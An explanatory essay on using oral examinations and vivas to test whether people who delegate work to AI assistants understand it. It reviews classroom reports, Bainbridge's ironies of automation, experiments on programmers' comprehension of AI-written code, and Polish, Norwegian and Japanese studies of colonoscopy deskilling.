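# Oral examinations as a check on overreliance on AI assistants

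## Why examine the people who oversee AI work

An oral examination is a live examination in which the examiner's next question depends on the candidate's last answer. It is usually called a viva when candidates defend their own work, such as a thesis. Universities taught and tested students orally long before they set essays. Since generative AI became common, teachers have revived the format to find out whether people who hand work to an AI assistant understand what comes back. That understanding matters outside universities too, because the person who signs off AI work must catch the assistant's mistakes, which is hard to do without understanding the work.

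*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a course on managing AI products that the two taught at New York University's Stern School of Business. Students submitted project analyses with clear arguments, sensible tradeoffs and proper citations. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Ipeirotis comparing the work to a "McKinsey memo" after three rounds of editing. When the instructors began calling on students in class without warning, many got stuck after two follow-up questions, and many "could not walk through a single decision from their own work". The instructors thought the gap between the written work and the spoken answers was too consistent to be nerves, but this was their impression and they had not set out to measure it.

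The students had not broken any rule by using AI. "We encourage people to use AI," Ipeirotis told Washington Square News (2026), the university's student newspaper. He was concerned that some students took the output at face value and submitted it without understanding it. Software that detects AI-written text would not help in such a class, because everyone may use AI and the instructor needs to find out what each student knows. An employer who buys AI assistants for the whole office likewise needs to find out what employees understand.

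### What finished work used to show

A good analysis used to be fair evidence that its author understood the subject. Some people copied or paid someone else to write it, but most had to think it through themselves. With an AI assistant, they no longer have to. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a report by England's university regulator, the Office for Students, draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. It concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge those assessments test.

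One way to see the change is to compare people's marks for unsupervised work with their marks under supervision. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it has no predictive value. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a pandemic-era study of about 2,000 students in 18 courses that found a correlation of 0.59. Even before modern AI assistants were public, then, unsupervised scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in supervised ones.

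Topaz and Bahl study an economics course at Brown University in spring 2026. The professor gave a closed-book, take-home midterm on the honor system, then a supervised final. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average score fell from 95.7 to 48.8 out of 100, and the correlation between a student's two scores was 0.06. In their simulations, innocent explanations such as anxiety or a harder exam left a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. They do not conclude that the students cheated. A final on substantially different material could also have produced such a low correlation, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which students, if any, had help.

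The evidence from mathematics courses is more mixed. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.50 between homework and midterm scores in Business Calculus, but only 0.19 to 0.29 in the more conceptual Calculus III. The paper interprets the lower figures as a sign that Calculus III homework now measures the AI tool rather than the student. But if nearly everyone in a class gets high homework marks, the correlation would be weak simply because those marks vary so little.

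The largest body of data comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China and compared those who took up AI with those who had not. Within about six months of a student's first use, homework scores rose by 18% and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, while scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. The students chose whether to use AI and reported their own start dates, so this is not an experiment, but the two groups' scores had moved in parallel until the adopters started. Most of the loss was among the 81% of users whose fast, high-scoring homework looked outsourced. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Equally good homework could therefore come from students who knew quite different amounts.

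But there is also evidence that AI has not distorted grades everywhere. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) examined how closely final grades followed students' earlier scores on the SAT or ACT, the standardized tests used in American admissions. The link weakened over time, but no more in courses where AI could do the work than in courses where it could not. However, a course grade usually combines many pieces of work, some of them supervised, and an admissions test measures abilities students had before university. Neither is strong evidence of whether someone can explain a polished report they submitted.

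### The job that remains

Delegation means handing a task to an AI assistant while remaining responsible for the result. The person must then oversee the AI, monitoring its work closely enough to notice errors and to correct, stop or reject it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that commercial chatbots come with similar advice to check their answers. Overreliance is accepting AI output without the understanding or scrutiny needed to notice when it is wrong. The term predates chatbots; Parasuraman and Riley, in a survey of how people use automation, classed overreliance as misuse that results in failures of monitoring and biased decisions.

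The best-known account of why oversight is harder than it sounds is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

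Taking over from automatic controls requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may handle the plant like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

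Knowledge fades in the same way, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge's example is any subject the reader once passed a school examination in and has not thought about since, which suggests that a single examination is not a lasting check. She adds that people acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom theory does not stick without practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.

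Bainbridge also distinguishes long-term knowledge of a plant from awareness of its current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that awareness. Even an expert doesn't have that time when summoned by an alarm. Managers made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but this does little to help because, as Bainbridge observes, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

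Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier studies of operators, and office work differs from control-room work. A manager can usually set aside an AI-written market analysis until tomorrow, while a reactor operator may have only seconds to act. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, narrow that difference. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them. Their position paper applies Bainbridge's reasoning to agents and gathers other people's findings, so it makes the decline of overseers plausible but doesn't measure its size.

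### Not following, fading skill and deference

An overseer may let bad work through for any of three reasons, and an employer who confuses these reasons will choose the wrong remedy.

The person may never have followed this particular piece of work. Examples include the Stern students who could not explain their own design decisions and a programmer who approves a change after reading only the summary. General competence does not protect against this. Bainbridge's operator, who arrives without a picture of the plant, has a similar problem. The remedy is to spend time with the work itself.

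Or the person may have lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called skill atrophy. This differs from never having learned it, which Mitchell and colleagues fear will happen to newcomers who use agents from their first day. An examiner can't tell the two apart from a single examination and needs an earlier result for the same person, or at least a record of their work from before the AI was introduced.

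The last reason is deference. The person has the skill and could follow the work, but goes along with the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, which covers both following wrong advice and missing problems the system did not flag. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop reading them.

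A 2025 dispute over the programming language OCaml shows that people can understand AI-written work and still defer to the AI on parts of it. A contributor offered the project more than 13,000 lines of AI-written code to improve debugging. In the discussion thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he said that he had not written a line of it but had supervised the AI for several days, and that he could follow and reason about the result. The tests passed. According to BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, some of the files credited a developer at another company who had worked on a similar feature. When reviewers asked why, he replied, as the programmer joshua stein (2025) quotes him, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." He may well have understood the debugging code, but he accepted the AI's choice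 of author without question.

An oral examination can test directly for the first two problems. An examiner can ask why the analysis uses one measure of success and not another, and someone who never followed the work will have little to say. An examiner can also set an unfamiliar problem for the candidate to solve without an AI assistant, which shows whether they have the skill. Deference is harder to test because the examination removes the conditions that produce it. The candidate is alert, knows that someone is checking, and has no AI answer to accept. A senior engineer could explain database security very well in an examination and still approve an insecure change the next day, after reviewing dozens of other requests.

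Examinations may still reduce deference indirectly, if people who expect questions read more carefully. *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (Jocelyn Gecker, 2026) quotes a Cornell student who said that a "live check-in holds you accountable", but this is one student's comment about study habits. Watching reviewers at work is a better way to find out whether they defer, for instance by planting a known error in otherwise sound material and seeing whether they catch it.

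### One piece of work or a standing skill

An examination of someone who oversees AI work can test whether they know what a particular piece of work does, why it takes the form it does and where it might fail. It can also test a general skill that they should be able to apply to work they have never seen. Ipeirotis and Rizakos tested both in their final examination. In the first part, students answered questions about their own project, including its data, its modeling choices and the ways it could fail. The second part covered a business case from the semester's material.

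Someone who passes an examination on one piece of work may still fail an examination of their general skill, and vice versa. A weak analyst can learn to defend a single report in an evening, and an excellent analyst can fail when questioned on a report that a colleague's AI assistant produced an hour ago. Questions about a piece of work are most useful before anyone relies on it, while general skill changes over months and needs checking at intervals.

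Preparing to defend AI-made work also means something different in a university than in an office. Students can study work they did not do before they are examined on it, so a university learns less about who wrote an essay, even if Ipeirotis and Rizakos are right to argue that students cannot improvise consistent answers about the decisions in such work. This preparation is not a problem for an employer who wants a competent overseer, because someone who has studied the AI's work well enough to defend it is ready to oversee it. Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell, takes roughly this view. He told Gecker that his oral defenses give students a reason to do the problem sets, or at least to understand them well enough to explain.

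### Who asks such questions now

Several times a semester, each of Schaffer's 70 students hands in a problem set and then defends it orally for 20 minutes. The instructors grade only the defense. Gecker found other versions at Cornell, from 30-minute "final conversations" in religious studies to four-minute mock interviews in an engineering class of 180. At the University of Pennsylvania, the head of the teaching center described "a massive shift toward in-person assessments", both written and oral.

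European business schools are moving the same way. ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams* (September 2026) summarizes a report by the Graduate Management Admission Council, an association of business schools, which interviewed ten deans. Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal has lengthened its thesis defenses, and Frankfurt School is bringing back oral examinations. Nova's dean expects an AI-written thesis to be "obvious in 30 seconds". This is a confident guess about detecting authorship, and it doesn't cover how long it takes to judge a student's understanding.

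In November 2026, England's Office for Students called for more assessment that students cannot complete with AI, and its guidance lists vivas among the options. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, object that universities are starting to use oral exams without teaching students to speak, which favors those who arrive with practice. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, warns that examiners who mark fluency will penalize students who stammer. Both complaints concern how examiners run and mark a viva, and would also apply in a workplace.

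Software teams already question people about their work in code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change and asks its author about it, usually in writing, before accepting it. Some people now propose an "explanation gate", which would make a satisfactory explanation a formal condition of acceptance. The OCaml maintainers had no such rule when they asked about the stray author's name, and they rejected the code mainly for other reasons. These included the lack of prior discussion of the design, legal doubt over copyright, and the burden of reviewing and maintaining 13,000 lines with few people to do it.

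## How much people understand of work they have just delegated

The Stern instructors could not tell whether AI had caused their students' poor answers, because the same students might have struggled to explain work they had done without it. Since late 2025, several research teams have run experiments that address this question. Some compare people who work with an AI assistant to people who work without one, others have the same people work both ways, and all test the participants soon after they finish. Almost all the participants were programmers or computer science students. They took comprehension tests on a screen rather than oral examinations, but the tests measure the kind of understanding that an examiner in a viva would look for.

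### Learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use AI to work with an unfamiliar tool still learn how the tool works. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for writing programs that switch between several tasks. Each had 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

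The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen hand-coder would beat a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the gap was widest on debugging questions, where participants had to work out what was wrong with a piece of code. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

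Anthropic's explanation is that the hand-coders ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Many of those errors involved the Trio concepts the quiz covered.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Scores varied far more within the AI group than between the two groups.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
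| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

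Weighted by group size, the twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the hand-coders, while the twelve who left the writing or debugging to the AI averaged about 33%. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The slowest group had the lowest score, whereas slow work had seemed to be a sign of learning in the Chinese school data.

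These groups are very small, and Engineer's Codex, a software engineering blog, points out that the highest score comes from just two people. Participants also chose how they worked, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the AI caused their scores.

The blog also objects that the quiz left out code writing, where AI helps most, and so favored people who had practiced what it tested. This objection is fair against claims about programmers' overall ability, but it matters less for oversight, because someone who supervises AI-written code mostly needs to read it and find its faults. The blog's stronger objection is that the study measured what people learned from a 35-minute tutorial, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about skill.

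### Questions about one's own code

An overseer has to understand a particular piece of work as well as the tools behind it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 54 computer science students about code they had just produced. Each student built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant, in which players place two symbols per turn, with one of two randomly assigned assistants. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly, and the student accepted or rejected each edit. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student still had to write the program.

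The students did not know they would have to answer questions afterwards. Each was asked up to twelve about their own code and could see only short snippets of it. Some questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. Others required students to explain what a snippet was for, or to predict how the website would behave if the snippet changed.

The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, except on predicting the effect of a change, where the gap was not reliable. That exception matters because predicting such effects is closer to an overseer's job than remembering a function's name.

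Next, the students had to extend their games, for instance by adding a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse.

Among students who used the chatbot, those who had done well on an earlier web programming quiz built better games. Among students who used the agent, weak and strong students built equally good games, but the strong students still understood their code better.

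The loss was smaller in an experiment that included professionals. For *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each. Participants could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other. The 14 professional developers in the group were asked to write a gift-list program and add features to the game Snake. The researchers considered interviewing everyone afterwards but did not have time, so an AI model generated questions about each person's code, such as where it performed a certain step or why the person had chosen one approach. Participants answered in writing, and the researchers marked the answers after discarding questions that were trivial or made no sense.

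With AI, the median completeness score rose from 35 to 84 out of 100, while the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. After adjusting for the task, the person's experience and the length of the program, the researchers estimated that AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points.

Participants could look at their code while they answered, so someone who did not know where the program saved its scores could find out by reading it. This probably accounts for much of the contrast with Balepur and colleagues' results. People went back to the code more often after working with AI, switching between windows a median of 44 times compared with 26 without it. The questions were also too easy to show the full difference, since many people without AI got every question right.

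The loss was much larger on one task, in which master's students wrote a set of tests for a movie database. Those who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. This was also the task where AI had helped most with the work. But only about a dozen students did it in total.

### Finding errors in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closest to testing oversight, because their participants had to find mistakes. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each person solved one task by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests.

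An experimenter then made four changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, to each of a participant's solutions, and five to a ready-made solution for the task the participant had not attempted. The participants, who had not known about this test in advance, searched all three programs for the changes. They found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. In the researchers' statistical model, each change took 32.5 seconds to find in handwritten code, 41.6 seconds in AI code and 87.2 seconds in unseen code.

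The difference between handwritten and AI code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), but that between AI code and unseen code was very clear. People evidently learn something by prompting an AI and fitting its answers together, and are better placed to check the result than a colleague who has never seen it. Still, participants missed 20% of the changes in their AI code and 11.5% in their handwritten code, so delegation raised the share they missed by almost three quarters.

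Memory may explain part of this. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the changes in their handwritten code by remembering the original, and 34.3% of those in their AI code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. This limits what an employer can conclude from the result, because a mistake that an AI makes has usually been in the work from the start. The overseer has no correct version to remember and must reason about what the code does.

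The participants understood the AI's code less well, but they did not check it more. In the screen recordings, they ran the supplied tests and the program about as often for AI code as for handwritten code. Ten admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Asking people whether they understand

Asking people how well they understand their work would be a much easier check. Oertel and colleagues did this before the search for errors, using a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 reported understanding the handwritten and AI code equally well, 12 reported understanding the handwritten code better, and 3 reported understanding the AI code better. About half reported no difference, although the group as a whole did worse on AI code.

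The paper does not report those 18 people's results separately, so some of them may really have understood both programs equally well. The ratings were informative, since each extra point went with a 20% reduction in the time needed to find a change. But the scale barely separated people at the top. For handwritten code, 24 of the 33 gave themselves a 5 and the other nine a 4. For AI code, 17 gave themselves a 5 and ten a 4. A low rating is therefore a useful warning, but a high one is weak evidence that the person understands the code. Unlike these volunteers, an employee whose manager is deciding whether to trust their work also has a reason to choose a 5.

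People answered differently when the question was general. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment, every participant agreed that they usually understand AI-generated code less well than their own. They may have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But they may also have known that AI code is generally harder to follow and still overlooked the problem in the program at hand. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but an AI had written that program too.

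Other experiments also suggest that people notice some of the loss. Balepur and colleagues' agent users reported weaker understanding but preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 novice programmers, reports that those who used AI performed better but retained less and felt less ownership of the code. An employee may therefore knowingly submit work they do not fully understand, and admit this only if their manager asks.

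People seem to be worse at judging their own mental effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short Java programs with and without Google's Gemini chatbot. As they read, they pressed a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder buzzed, which it did every few seconds. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking up more attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, but their ratings of how hard they had worked did not change. A person's feeling that a review was easy is therefore weak evidence that it took little effort.

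### Experiments that found little or no difference

White and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot changed how well students understood the programs. That result is weak evidence about delegation, because the students used AI to explain code that someone else had written, and most scored close to the maximum with or without the chatbot.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant study, because it tested work on an existing program, which is what most professional programmers do. Fifteen graduate students added features to a sports website of 3,818 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each half-hour session, they answered eight questions about how the website worked. With Copilot, their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests, up from 4.2, and they took about half as long on the first part of the task. Their comprehension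 scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

The experiment is only weak evidence that Copilot let the students do more work without harming their understanding, because with 15 people it could have detected only a large effect. The students also always used Copilot second, after half an hour of working with the same website, so their scores should have improved if nothing else had changed. They did not, so Copilot may have canceled out the benefit of that practice. Even if it did no harm, the students had produced more working code without knowing any more about the system it belonged to.

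The same experiment provides some of the best evidence on students' habits when working with Copilot, which Qiao and colleagues compared after splitting the students at the median comprehension score. After writing or inserting code, the higher-scoring half went back to look at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring half spent 8.2% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the lower-scoring half. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions. As with Shen and Tamkin's groups, it is unclear whether good habits produced understanding or better programmers had better habits.

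Martin-Lopez and colleagues also found almost no loss among their 34 undergraduates, who averaged 82% with AI and 85% without it. They suspect that some of the tasks left few design decisions to ask about. If so, AI does less damage to understanding when the work involves little judgment, or at least the damage is harder for an examiner to detect. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people showed no major difference overall. In that experiment, too, participants who let the AI direct the work struggled with comprehension once they had to work without AI.

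These results fit a modest average loss of understanding better than a collapse. The loss was large when people had delegated most of the writing and had to answer without looking at the work, and small when they could consult it or had stayed involved in it.

### Comprehension debt

In a short experiment, a person who does not understand the code can usually catch up by reading it, but in a long project, what they don't understand can accumulate. The software developer Jason Gorman introduced the term "comprehension debt" for this, and *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain it. The term adapts "technical debt", which refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Engineers can find technical debt by inspecting the code, but they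 can't find comprehension debt this way, because a program can be well written and pass all its tests while nobody on the team understands it.

Oertel and colleagues' experiment shows the debt on a very small scale. Participants saved about ten minutes by programming with AI. They then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors but still overlooked more of them.

Ahmad studied a longer period, reading 621 diary entries from 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who built an app in teams over eight weeks. Some students pasted in AI-written code that worked, then found weeks later that they could not change it. One had "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax" of the programming language. Ahmad also describes a vicious circle in which students turn to AI because they lack knowledge, the AI does the work that would have taught them, and they remain unable to tell when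 it is wrong. Other students avoided this by asking the AI for explanations or by rewriting its code until they understood it, a self-imposed version of the explanation gate. The diaries make the process plausible, but they do not include a test of understanding and cannot show how fast the debt grows.

### From the experiments to the office

The experiments with comprehension tests had between 15 and 69 participants, and the tasks lasted at most 75 minutes. Testing people straight afterwards shows whether they understood the work, but not what they will remember next month or how months of AI use affect their skills. Several experiments also tested people without warning, which may exaggerate the loss. Oertel and colleagues kept their purpose secret because of earlier research by Grinschgl and colleagues, in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test.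 In that research, the loss almost disappeared when participants knew about the test in advance.

That is encouraging for an employer who plans to announce vivas. But Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew that a quiz was coming, and the AI group still scored 17 points lower. They were in a hurry, as employees often are. An announcement may do little unless people also have time to study the AI's work.

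Another limitation is that both studies used AI models well behind those now in use. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On one of Oertel and colleagues' tasks, the model failed at the first attempt in all ten trials, so participants had to engage with the code to get it working. With a better model, they would not have had to do this and might have understood less. Oertel and colleagues point out, however, that a better model could also write code closer to what people expect, which would be easier to follow. The movie-database result favors the possibility that better models reduce understanding, because understanding fell furthest where AI had helped most, but that group was very small.

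Nearly all of this evidence is about code, and there is much less about reports, legal advice or financial analysis. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues of 54 people writing essays, in which ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their text and showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Neither measure shows whether they could have defended their essays. Programmers can at least run their code to see whether it works, but someone who signs off a market analysis often has no such test, so a failure to understand it could go unnoticed for longer.

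When an employer is choosing whom to examine, how people use the AI is a better clue than how weak their work looks, since agents can make weak and strong people's work look alike. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Oertel and colleagues found that people who copied more of the task description into their prompts, or kept more of the AI's code, were slower to find errors. An employer may be able to see such habits in the AI tool's records. These habits are a reason to question someone, but they don't prove that the person will fail to answer.

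Seniority is a poor reason to exempt anyone from an oral examination. Skilled programmers understood more in both experiments, but seniority is not the same as skill. Among Oertel and colleagues' participants, those who rated their general programming ability higher found errors faster. At the same level of self-rated ability, each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per error.

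## How unaided skill changes after months of automation

An experienced employee may oversee an AI very well when it arrives but poorly a year later. The short experiments with programmers cannot show whether this happens. To detect skill atrophy, researchers need people who were competent before automation, used it for months and were then tested without it. Few office workers take such a test, but hospitals record what doctors find and airlines train pilots in simulators, so the best evidence on lasting loss comes from medicine and aviation.

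### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems for colonoscopy analyze the video live and mark anything that looks like a growth.

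*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

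The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less across the image when they had AI, and one by Du-Crow and colleagues in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments concern attention, which a doctor can lose without losing any ability. A reminder may be enough to get a doctor searching carefully again, but a doctor who can no longer recognize a subtle adenoma needs retraining.

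### Objections to the Polish study

A before-and-after comparison is only fair if nothing else changed, but the Polish clinics also became busier. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

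Patients in the second period were also slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and more of them were men (45%, up from 38%). Older people and men have more adenomas, so the age difference would mean fewer adenomas in the second period and the sex difference would mean more. The researchers adjusted for both, but the clinics had no recorded reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies, which makes it hard to know how alike the two groups were. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some differences probably remained after the adjustment. Zhou also notes that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, and even skilled doctors find less when they hurry.

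On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than on the AI-free days but less than before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work it had already harmed. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed, either of which would have lowered detection on both kinds of day.

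With only nineteen doctors, a few could also dominate the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

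Another objection concerns the study's secondary outcomes. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find these results difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The first result is weak support for their objection, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the study was too small to be sure of the drop. The result for advanced adenomas is more reassuring, because it gives no indication that the doctors missed more of the growths most likely to become cancer. But these growths are so rare that a study of this size could have missed a large change.

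In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute that it is bad news, calling it "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Replying in the same issue, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

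### Later colonoscopy studies

Mori also worked on a trial, run between 2021 and 2025, that came closer to testing this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (an adenoma or other growth) of 5 millimeters or more. Before the trial, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

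| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once they were working without AI again, neither group did significantly worse than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times their original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, so the trial makes a lasting fall of that size unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

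The trial may have missed a loss for several reasons. AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill. The trial excluded polyps under 5 millimeters, which an inattentive doctor would most easily miss. It also had no comparison group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors should have improved with practice over the roughly two years they took to finish. Three of the seven got worse, two improved and two stayed the same.

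Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The harm might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI completely. This would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill.

But another study casts doubt on this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) tracked doctors at a single center for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without, matched for similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the center introduced AI improved in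 the rooms without it, while the others showed no significant change.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but points out that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Okumura and colleagues wrote in their *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) that studies of the question differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a definitive conclusion.

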